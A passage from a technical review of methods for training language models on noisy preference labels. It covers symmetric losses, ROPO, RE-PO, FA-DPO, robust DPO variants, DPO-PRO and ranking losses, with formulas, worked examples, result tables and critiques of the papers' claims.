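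| unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a margin of −4, a label has about 55 times as much weight under cross-entropy as under the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss's smaller weight is useful if the label is wrong, but it slows learning if the label is correct and the model is wrong. This can happen if, for instance, the model learned early in training to prefer longer responses and the label favors a short, accurate one. If a pair's margin moved only under its own gradient, climbing from −4 to 0 would take about 13 times as long with the sigmoid loss as with cross-entropy at the same learning rate, and with the ramp loss the margin would never reach 0.

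This is less of a problem for DPO because training starts with the language model equal to the reference model. Every margin therefore starts at zero, where the sigmoid and ramp losses have their largest gradients. Correct labels are at risk only when learning from other pairs makes their margins negative.

A symmetric loss also can't recover how strong a preference is. If a share q of the labels on a pair favours one response, the average loss at margin m is (2q − 1) ℓ(m) + (1 − q) C. For any q above one half, the average sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin and the average ramp loss is lowest at any margin of 1 or more, so the minimising margins are the same whether 60% or 90% of annotators agree.

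In the earlier reward model, accuracy was worth 5 points and each of two steps in politeness was worth 2. Given unlimited honest labels on pairs that differ in only one of these respects, cross-entropy recovers both values and ranks an accurate, curt response above an inaccurate, very polite one. A symmetric loss only establishes that accuracy and politeness are both good, so it needs labels that compare the two directly to rank these responses. When such labels exist, it can do better than cross-entropy. In the earlier example of four responses, cross-entropy ranked A and B wrongly unless enough labels compared them directly. With the sigmoid loss and unlimited labels, any share of direct comparisons above zero is enough.

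Nishimori and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is sufficient for training a language model. Their proof for DPO-style scores rests on an identity for the average true reward r of the trained model π:

average r under π − average r under π_ref = covariance of r and π/π_ref, for responses drawn from π_ref

If the ratio π/π_ref always rises with the true reward, the covariance is positive and the trained model beats the reference model. This is a weak guarantee because the proof doesn't quantify the improvement.

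Bounded symmetric losses also give up convexity. A convex loss has no false minima in the margin and no flat stretches where training stalls before reaching the optimum. For pairs, only a straight line is both convex and symmetric. If ℓ(m) is convex, so is ℓ(−m), which makes C − ℓ(−m) concave. By symmetry, C − ℓ(−m) equals ℓ(m), so ℓ is both convex and concave, and therefore a straight line. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of classes, if the loss treats all classes alike. A developer who wants symmetry therefore has to choose between the linear unhinged loss, which has no lower bound, and a nonconvex loss, which is hard to optimize. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that symmetric losses usually underfit, and proposes losses that give up exact symmetry but are still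 minimized by putting all the probability on the most likely label.

### Mixtures with cross-entropy

Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018, is a compromise. For a preference pair it is

[1 − σ(m)^k] / k

where k is a constant between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as k goes to 0 and equals the mean absolute error at k = 1. With k = 0.5, a label at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.13, between the two extremes in the table. For k below 1 the loss isn't symmetric, so some bias from reversed labels remains.

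Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, a revised version of their paper on noise tolerance, add the two losses instead:

ROPO loss = 4α / (1 + α)² × [log(1 + exp(−m)) + α σ(−m)]

The fraction in front only sets the largest possible weight to 1. The researchers mostly use α = 14, so the sigmoid loss counts 14 times as much as cross-entropy. A label at a margin of −4 then has a weight of 0.31, and the weight stays above 0.25 however negative the margin becomes. Labels that the model strongly disagrees with can therefore still have an effect, whether they are correct or reversed.

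The small share of cross-entropy also keeps the optimal margins finite. With 20% of labels reversed and unlimited data, the ROPO loss turns true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 into 2.5, 3.2 and 3.7, while plain cross-entropy turns them into 0.57, 0.99 and 1.32. Both losses distort the gaps but still distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, which the sigmoid loss does not.

### A test on images of digits

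Nishimori and colleagues first tested the symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, using the digit itself as the true score. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, reversed some at random, and trained a small image network for 100 passes through the data. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five seeds.

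| Loss | No reversals | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise cross-entropy | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

With 20% or 40% of labels reversed, the sigmoid and ramp losses beat cross-entropy by 10 to 13 points, but the theorem does not explain why. It concerns unlimited data, as the researchers acknowledge, and with unlimited data cross-entropy also ranks correctly at any ε below one half if every combination of digits is about equally common, as it was here. Cross-entropy's fall to 58.3% must therefore come from fitting individual wrong labels over 100 passes. The more likely explanation for the gap is that the sigmoid and ramp losses have a small gradient at negative margins, which slows this fitting but doesn't prevent it, since both losses also dropped by more than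 20 points. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in classification, where two methods improved quickly and then stalled or got worse as the network gradually fitted the wrong labels.

The lead on data without reversed labels is probably real too. About 9% of the labels generated by the Bradley-Terry model favour the smaller digit, mostly when the digits are one or two apart, so even the "clean" data contained labels that were better ignored.

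The unhinged loss did badly because it is a straight line, so minimizing it pushes a digit's score up without limit if the digit wins more comparisons than it loses, and down without limit otherwise. The researchers capped scores at 20 and −20. If the digits 5 to 9 end up at the upper cap and 0 to 4 at the lower one, the network correctly orders the 25 of 45 digit pairs that span the two groups and gets about half of the other 20 right by chance. Its accuracy would then be 77.8%, which nearly matches the reported 77.7%.

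### Results on language models

For their main test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH) and on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They made one pass through the data and used the same β and learning rate for every loss. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each generated response was more helpful than a reference response. The win rates below are averages over ten seeds, which varied the generated responses.

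| Loss | HH, 0% reversed | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% reversed | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| conservative DPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
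| sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

With 40% of labels reversed, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Roughly half of each lead was present without reversals, perhaps because the original labels contain errors or because this β and learning rate suited the sigmoid loss better. Resistance to the added errors accounts for only the remaining 1.2 points on HH and 2.2 on UltraFeedback. The ramp loss, which performed best on the digits, was no better than DPO on HH with 40% of labels reversed.

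Robust DPO stayed within half a point of DPO at every error rate, and conservative DPO was up to 1.6 points worse. When no labels are reversed, ε is 0 and both corrected losses are identical to DPO, so the differences of 0.1 to 0.2 points in those columns are due to chance. The paper's appendix gives a formula for robust DPO that adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it, which would make the method a rescaled form of label smoothing. If the code contains the same mistake, the experiment did not test robust DPO.

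The ROPO loss came much closer to the sigmoid loss. It scored slightly higher on HH without reversals, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two on HH with 40% reversals. On UltraFeedback at 40%, the sigmoid loss was clearly ahead. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes a more modest claim. It drops "Robust" from the title and describes SymPO's performance at high error rates as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

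### Filtering out suspect pairs

The full ROPO method changes the loss and also filters the training data. After a round of training, it computes the loss of every training pair, discards the 20% with the largest losses, and trains again on the rest. Liang and colleagues derive this procedure from the single problem of minimizing a weighted sum of the losses. Each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 80% of the number of pairs. For fixed scores, the best solution gives the pairs with the smallest losses a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Neither training nor filtering can raise the weighted sum, so it converges, though not necessarily to its lowest possible value.

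Liang and colleagues attribute the filter's success to their loss, which they say separates wrong labels from correct ones better than DPO's does. The loss does this only indirectly, by shaping the model that produces the margins. For any given model, cross-entropy, the sigmoid loss and the ROPO loss all fall as the margin rises, so all three would discard the same pairs. When Llama 2 7B was trained on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, artificially reversed labels made up about 34% of the discarded pairs with DPO and 60% with ROPO, so even ROPO's filter discarded two correct labels for every three wrong ones.

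Discarding a pair also discards its prompt, so ROPO tries to replace the pair. The model writes several new responses to the prompt, and ROPO pairs each one with each of the two original responses, always labelling the original as better. It keeps the new pair with the smallest loss. No one checks these labels, and more of them will be wrong as the model improves and more of its responses are better than the originals.

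In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model or, for TL;DR, with the preferred summaries. Alpaca Comparison is another dialogue dataset. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% reversed | DPO, 40% reversed | ROPO, 0% reversed | ROPO, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
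| Mistral 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

These leads are far larger than those in the SymPO experiments, especially on summaries. Part of the difference comes from longer training. With Mistral 7B on TL;DR and 20% of labels reversed, ROPO led DPO by 68.8 to 56.8 after one pass. After three passes, ROPO rose to 77.8 and DPO fell to 48.6.

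When labels are reversed, changing the loss appears to help more than filtering in Liang and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, although they call filtering the most effective part of their method. With 40% of labels reversed, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3, adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and then adding replacement pairs lowered it to 87.7. The new loss also contributed more than filtering with 20% reversed. With no labels reversed, the new loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, though that DPO figure comes from a model that other researchers trained and published.

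Someone also has to choose how many pairs the filter discards, which is a weaker form of the question that symmetric losses avoid, namely how many labels are wrong. The researchers recommend 20% because they believe that preference data usually contain 20–30% errors, but they acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too many or too few pairs. In the conference version of *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the method also outperformed all the methods it was compared with under four more realistic kinds of noise.

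### A robotics test with no difference

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found no benefit from using mean absolute error instead of cross-entropy. They had a vision-language model judge which of two images showed a simulated robot closer to finishing its task. They then trained a scoring model on these labels with each loss and used its scores to guide the robot's learning. On four tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, the robot learned about equally fast with both losses.

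The labels were very poor, with accuracy between 47.7% and 59.4%, when always choosing the same position would have given 49.5%. The labelling model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Müller and Kudenko suggest that mean absolute error did not help because the errors came from this bias and were not arbitrary. But they drew the images in random order, which turns a position bias into random reversals, and mean absolute error should handle those.

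It is more likely that the experiment had little chance of showing a difference. On two of the four tasks the labels contained almost no information, so a model trained with either loss had little to learn from. The scores also only supplemented the true reward for finishing the task, and were added in a way that cannot change which behaviour is best. A worse scoring model could therefore have made the robot learn more slowly, but could not have taught it the wrong goal.

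## Can training find the wrong labels or guard against the worst case?

ROPO's filter either keeps a pair or discards it. A finer approach estimates how likely each label is to be correct and weights it accordingly. Another strategy trains the model for the worst data one could plausibly have collected, without looking for wrong labels. Both strategies depend on the model's own margins, sometimes in opposite ways.

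### Estimating whether a label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, return to the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues considered and set aside:

−log [(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

RE-PO (robust enhanced policy optimization) minimizes this loss while estimating ε. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for models with an unobserved quantity, which here is whether each label is correct.

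Each round begins by computing the probability w that a label is correct, given the current model and the current ε:

w = (1 − ε) σ(m) / [(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

Equivalently, the odds that the label is correct are (1 − ε)/ε times exp(m). With ε = 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1 when the margin is 0. A margin of 2 multiplies them by 7.39, which gives w = 0.97. A margin of −2 divides them by 7.39, which gives w = 0.35. So a label still has about a one in three chance of being correct even when the model gives the opposite preference a probability of 88%.

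The model then trains on the loss w ℓ(m) + (1 − w) ℓ(−m), with w held fixed. This is label smoothing with a separate amount, 1 − w, for each label.

Finally, RE-PO re-estimates ε as one minus the average w. If the dataset identifies its annotators, RE-PO estimates a separate error rate for each. Suppose an annotator has labelled four pairs, with margins of 2, 2, 2 and −2. The average w is 0.81, so the estimate of ε falls from 0.20 to 0.19, and the next round starts from 0.19. If the margins never changed, the estimate would settle at 0.17. At that rate, honest disagreement and errors together would make one label in four contradict the model. In practice, Cao and colleagues update after every small batch and move the reliability estimate only a tenth of the way towards the batch's average.

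### A doubted label still counts

RE-PO reverses the update only when the annotator's estimated error rate, ε, is above one half, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns the update around, towards the true preference. A label pushes its margin m up by w − σ(m). When ε is below one half, w is always larger than σ(m) because the starting odds favour the label. At a margin of −2, the push is 0.351 − 0.119 = 0.23, compared with 0.88 under plain cross-entropy, so RE-PO reduces the push by about three quarters but still moves towards the doubted label.

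This matters if the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. A full round of training would then raise σ(m) to w, which adds log 4, or 1.39, to the margin. Starting from −2, the margin would be positive after two rounds, and the procedure would eventually give the label full weight. The other pairs hold the margin down, because the model learns general patterns from them that a wrong label contradicts. RE-PO can slow memorization of wrong labels but can't prevent it.

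### Results with one annotator and with 227

Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to DPO and three related losses. IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared error. SimPO and CPO both drop the reference model; SimPO also divides log-probabilities by length, and CPO adds a term that makes the preferred response more likely. The training data didn't identify annotators, so they used one error rate for all the labels. The scores below are win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare responses with reference outputs. They are corrected for that model's bias toward long responses.

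| Loss | Mistral 7B: plain | Mistral 7B: smoothed | Mistral 7B: RE-PO | Llama 3 8B: plain | Llama 3 8B: smoothed | Llama 3 8B: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the plain loss by 1.3 to 7.0 points in all eight comparisons, but label smoothing beat RE-PO in two. Robust DPO scored 28.1 and 37.3 on the two models, below plain DPO on both.

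The largest gain depends on the settings. With a starting reliability of 0.9, RE-PO raised Mistral's DPO score to 35.5, but with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 it reached only 30.9 to 31.4. Changing how fast the reliability estimate moves had a similar effect. The main result uses the settings that scored best on the same benchmark, so some of the seven-point gain probably comes from that choice. A gain of two or three points seems a safer expectation for this model.

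The MultiPref dataset is a better test of the idea because it identifies its 227 human annotators. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's score from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama, and the gains were almost as large with a different judge. Whatever the starting value, RE-PO's final reliability estimates were close to 1 for most annotators and much lower for a minority.

### When the model is the one that is wrong

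In *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026), Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability. The proof assumes that updates use unlimited data and that the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match people's true preferences. The theorem therefore shows that a calibrated model can identify unreliable annotators, but not that training on unreliable labels produces such a model.

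The estimate depends heavily on the model's calibration. For the annotator with one contradicting label in four, the estimated ε settles at 0.17 if the model's margins have a size of 2, and at 0.24 if the model is more confident and the margins have a size of 4. If the margins have a size of 1, the estimate is zero, because honest disagreement alone would explain the contradictions.

A more serious problem is that training with this loss is slow to correct a confidently wrong model, even when ε is fixed. When ε is 0.2, a correct label at a margin of −4 gets a w of only 0.07, so RE-PO discounts the labels that could correct the model.

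Cao and colleagues reply that they start from instruction-tuned models, which already have good preferences, and that training stayed stable across the settings they tried. They concede that RE-PO could fail with a badly misaligned starting model. But a good starting model helps DPO less than this suggests, because every DPO margin starts at zero however good the model is. Every label therefore starts with the same w, and later differences in w come from what the model has learned from the noisy labels. The argument is stronger for SimPO and CPO, whose scores don't depend on a reference model.

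The RE-PO paper also reports a controlled experiment in which a small model was trained on copies of UltraFeedback with randomly reversed labels, taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, both for one annotator and for two with different error rates. But random reversals are equally common in easy and hard pairs, so the experiment couldn't show whether RE-PO discounts correct labels on hard pairs. The paper also gives two examples of labels with very low w, and both look clearly wrong. In one, the prompt asked for a single category number, and the "better" response gave the right number but then invented and answered a series of unrelated questions. Two examples are too few to show how many correct labels also got a very low w.

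Cao and colleagues also don't address the worry about minority preferences. They assume that each pair has one noise-free preference and that any departure from it is an error. An annotator who consistently prefers thorough answers, when most people prefer short ones, therefore gets a lower reliability estimate, which applies to all her labels, including those about accuracy. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the effect of her label on a pair to which the model assigns a probability of 0.5 falls from 0.3 to 0.1. MultiPref contains real disagreement of this kind, and we can't tell from a higher average win rate whose preferences were sacrificed.

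### Error rates that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which uses the same likelihood as RE-PO but gives every pair its own ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and DPO scores, using the average and absolute difference of each. Swapping the two responses leaves all six features unchanged, so the prediction cannot depend on which response the annotator preferred. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

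This could protect some of the hard cases that RE-PO discounts. Suppose the model ranks two pairs opposite to their labels, each with a margin of −2. The first label keeps a push of 0.60 if the regression predicts an ε of 0.05 for its pair, while the second keeps a push of only 0.05 if its predicted ε is 0.4. The benefit depends on whether the features predict annotators' mistakes.

The researchers tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the better responses are much easier to recognize. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model orders correctly, and the win rate compares its responses with those of the model before preference training. The results are percentages for Pythia 1B.

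| Dataset and loss | Accuracy, 0% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, 0% reversed | Win rate, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| HH Golden, ROPO | 98.8 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 49.2 |
| HH Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 |

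With 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO is much more accurate than the other methods, but the test suits it unusually well. The researchers computed a reversal probability for each pair from the kinds of features FA-DPO uses, then reversed the label if that probability reached 0.8. The true error rate was therefore zero on some pairs and 100% on others. A method that learns this rule can reverse the labels in the second group and recover almost all the correct ones. The guarantees for robust DPO and symmetric losses require error rates below one half.

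The researchers made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features whenever they added errors, but only slightly, since its predicted probabilities still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Without added errors, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was almost five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no higher. Those results are more relevant to a developer with ordinary labels, because the errors in such labels may not be predictable from length or log-probability.

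The theory has a gap similar to RE-PO's. One theorem shows that the language model learns the right preferences if the regression predicts the right error rates. Another shows that the regression converges to the right error rates if the language model has the right preferences. Neither theorem covers training that starts with both the preferences and the error rates wrong.

### Preparing for the worst distribution

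Distributionally robust optimization guards against the worst case without trying to identify wrong labels. It minimizes the model's highest average loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ, the robustness radius, of the training data. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger ρ requires the model to do well on data that can differ more from the training set.

What this protects against depends on what may vary. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let prompts, responses and labels all vary together. One of their methods, KLDPO, measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the worst case then gives each training pair a weight proportional to

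exp(loss / τ)

where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius. Pairs with large losses count more, and these include many of the wrong labels. With τ = 1, a pair at a margin of −2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair at 2, on top of the larger gradient that cross-entropy already gives it.

Another version, by Mandal and colleagues (2025), measures distance by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves 10% of the probability from the pairs with the smallest losses to the pair with the largest. If that pair is mislabeled, it makes up at least a tenth of the training objective.

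Xu and colleagues designed their methods for a different problem, in which future users' preferences differ from the annotators'. In one test, they trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then evaluated it on mixtures with increasing shares of anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while KLDPO and a second method, based on Wasserstein distance, stayed stable. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with KLDPO than with DPO on following instructions (0.75 versus 0.62) but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). Neither test added wrong labels, so the results aren't evidence that KLDPO resists them.

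The two robust methods also need more data to tighten their error bounds. The bound for DPO with log-linear models shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but theirs shrink only with the fourth root, so halving the bound takes 4 times as many pairs for DPO and 16 times as many for the robust methods. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove this difference.

### Dr. DPO does the opposite

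Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also varies the weights of whole pairs within a KL radius. Its loss is

−β′ log [average of exp(−ℓ(m) / β′)]

where β′ is a positive constant, separate from DPO's β, and a smaller β′ corresponds to a larger radius. The minus sign inside the exponential reverses the weighting, so pairs with large losses count less. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing for the worst case. However, their formula maximizes the log-likelihood over the possible distributions, which means that it picks the distribution with the smallest loss. Dr. DPO trains for the best case near the data.

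This is also why Dr. DPO can resist wrong labels. At the recommended setting, β′ = 1, its loss is −log [average of σ(m)], because exp(−ℓ(m)) = σ(m). The average of σ(m) is one minus the average sigmoid loss. Over a whole dataset, the same scores therefore minimize both Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss, which tolerates random reversals even when ε is unknown. Like the sigmoid loss, Dr. DPO can't recover how strong a preference is.

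The next table compares the methods on two pairs, one whose label agrees with the model by a margin of 2 and one whose label disagrees by the same amount. It shows how strongly training on each pair pushes the model towards the response labelled as better, with the pairs' weights scaled to average 1.

| Method | What may vary or be uncertain | Push at margin 2 | Push at margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
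| DPO | nothing | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| RE-PO, ε = 0.2 | whether each label is correct | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | the weight of each pair, worst case | 0.03 | 1.55 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | the weight of each pair, best case | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. As the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2% and Dr. DPO's fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO already led by 2.6 points without added errors, and its lead grew only to 3.6 points at 40%, a pattern similar to that of the sigmoid loss in SymPO. Dr. DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of labels were reversed. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so the win rates may vary a good deal by chance.

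If the radius is too large, Dr. DPO gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's current ranking. At β′ = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 2 has about 485 million times the weight of a pair with a margin of −2. The model then learns almost entirely from labels that match its existing rankings, even where those rankings are wrong. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that loosens as β′ falls and the radius grows, so a larger radius needs more data. In their experiments, the best β′ was lower when more labels were wrong, so choosing it well still requires some idea of the error rate.

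### Varying only the preference probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that prompts and responses are reliable because developers control how they collect them. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets only the preference probability vary. For each pair it needs a soft label q, the estimated probability that one response is better, for example from several annotators' votes or from a reward model's scores. The worst case may then move q by up to

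c = √(ρ q(1 − q))

in either direction, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. A linear objective on an interval is largest at one end, so there is no difficult optimization to solve. The worst case always moves q against the model's current preference.

If m is the margin of the response that q refers to, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on the soft label plus a penalty:

q ℓ(m) + (1 − q) ℓ(−m) + c |m|

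A smaller c is used where q would otherwise leave the range. The penalty grows with the model's confidence and is largest for pairs on which opinion is nearly evenly divided. The table gives the margin at which the loss is lowest for three soft labels.

| Radius ρ | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 2.59 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
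| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |

A larger radius ρ weakens the preferences the model learns, and on some pairs it learns none. This happens when the soft label q is between 0.35 and 0.65 at ρ = 0.1, and between 0.15 and 0.85 at ρ = 1. If those soft labels are accurate, training discards useful information.

Unlike RE-PO, DPO-PRO does not treat a label as more likely to be wrong when it contradicts the model. If q is 0.7 and the model favours the other response, the worst case at ρ = 0.1 raises q to 0.84, which strengthens the label's effect on training. The penalty moves the model back towards indifference between the two responses, whether the model or the label is right. With a hard label, q is 0 or 1, c is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. A dataset with one vote per pair therefore gets no protection unless the developer first smooths the labels.

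Two newer methods apply a similar penalty to hard labels. *TPO* (2026) adds a constant times the margin to the loss only when the margin is positive, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) derives a penalty of the same form for pairs where its statistical test leaves only one plausible label. Both penalties limit overconfidence by keeping margins finite, but they don't reduce the influence of labels that the model's margins suggest are wrong. A reversed label at a margin of −4 still has its full weight of 0.98.

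### What the radius did in experiments

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback prompts with soft labels from a reward model. To add noise, they mixed each soft label with its opposite, giving the opposite a share α. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the same reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
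|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Without added noise, raising ρ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered DPO-PRO's score by 5.4 points, putting it below plain DPO. In Kim and colleagues' own results, DPO and Dr. DPO both did better than all three versions of DPO-PRO at α = 0.3, which contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures.

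The version with the largest radius did best at α = 0.6, but probably only because it hardly changed the model. When the opposite label has a share of 60%, every soft label gives the worse response the higher probability, so a model does better the less it learns. The soft labels also all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so at ρ = 0.1 the loss on every pair is lowest at a margin of zero, which is where DPO training starts.

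A second experiment concerned a maternal health programme in India that can make only a limited number of calls each week. Llama 3 8B learned to write reward functions that decide whom to call, using preferences from a language model that judged each pair ten times. With ρ = 0.1 and no added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. A robust method should have the higher win rate under noise, as DPO-PRO did at α = 0.3, but noise should not have raised its win rate by almost 29 points. The experiment is weak evidence for either ranking until someone repeats it with several training runs.

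## Does ranking several candidates at once help when the ranking is noisy?

An annotator who ranks four responses orders six pairs at once, but misplacing one response can put several of those pairs in the wrong order. The harm depends on which response is misplaced and on how the developer turns the ranking into a loss.

A developer has three common choices. She can keep only one pair, the response ranked first and one ranked lower, apply pairwise cross-entropy to all the pairs, as the InstructGPT researchers did, or use the Plackett-Luce loss. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that splitting a ranking into pairs is statistically less efficient, but efficiency is different from resistance to errors.

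### The same mistakes under three losses

Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, and this order is correct. The table shows the loss for six rankings an annotator might record. The single pair consists of the responses the annotator ranked first and last.

| Recorded ranking | One pair | All pairs, summed | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
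| B, A, C (top two swapped) | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| A, C, B (bottom two swapped) | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| C, A, B (worst promoted to first) | 1.31 | 3.75 | 2.72 |
| B, C, A (best demoted to last) | 1.31 | 3.75 | 3.53 |
| C, B, A (fully reversed) | 2.13 | 4.75 | 3.72 |

With a single pair, swapping two neighbours does no harm here. If the annotator swaps A and B, the model is trained to prefer B to C, which is correct. If she ranks C first, the only preference the model receives is wrong.

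When the loss sums over all pairs, reversing a pair adds exactly the gap between its two scores to the loss, because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Swapping A and B adds 1, and so does swapping B and C. Moving C to first place reverses its pairs with A and B, which adds 2 + 1 = 3. Moving A to last place also adds 3.

Plackett-Luce treats these errors differently. Suppose the label puts a response with score b directly ahead of one with a higher score a, and let R be the sum of the exponentials of the scores that come after both. The swap adds

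log [(exp(a) + R) / (exp(b) + R)]

At the bottom of the list R is zero, so swapping B and C adds their full gap of 1 to the loss. When A and B swap, C is still below them, so R is 1 and the swap adds only 0.81. For equal gaps in score, Plackett-Luce therefore penalizes a swap at the bottom more than one at the top.

### Promoting the worst response and demoting the best

All pairs and Plackett-Luce differ most when an annotator ranks a response far from its correct place. Under Plackett-Luce, an annotator who wrongly puts C first chooses it once, and the gradient can push its score up by at most 1. If she wrongly puts A last, she rejects it at all K − 1 stages, and the gradient can push its score down by up to K − 1. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, call the number of these rejections a response's exposure. In their main run, the scores of the rejected responses fell in order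 of exposure.

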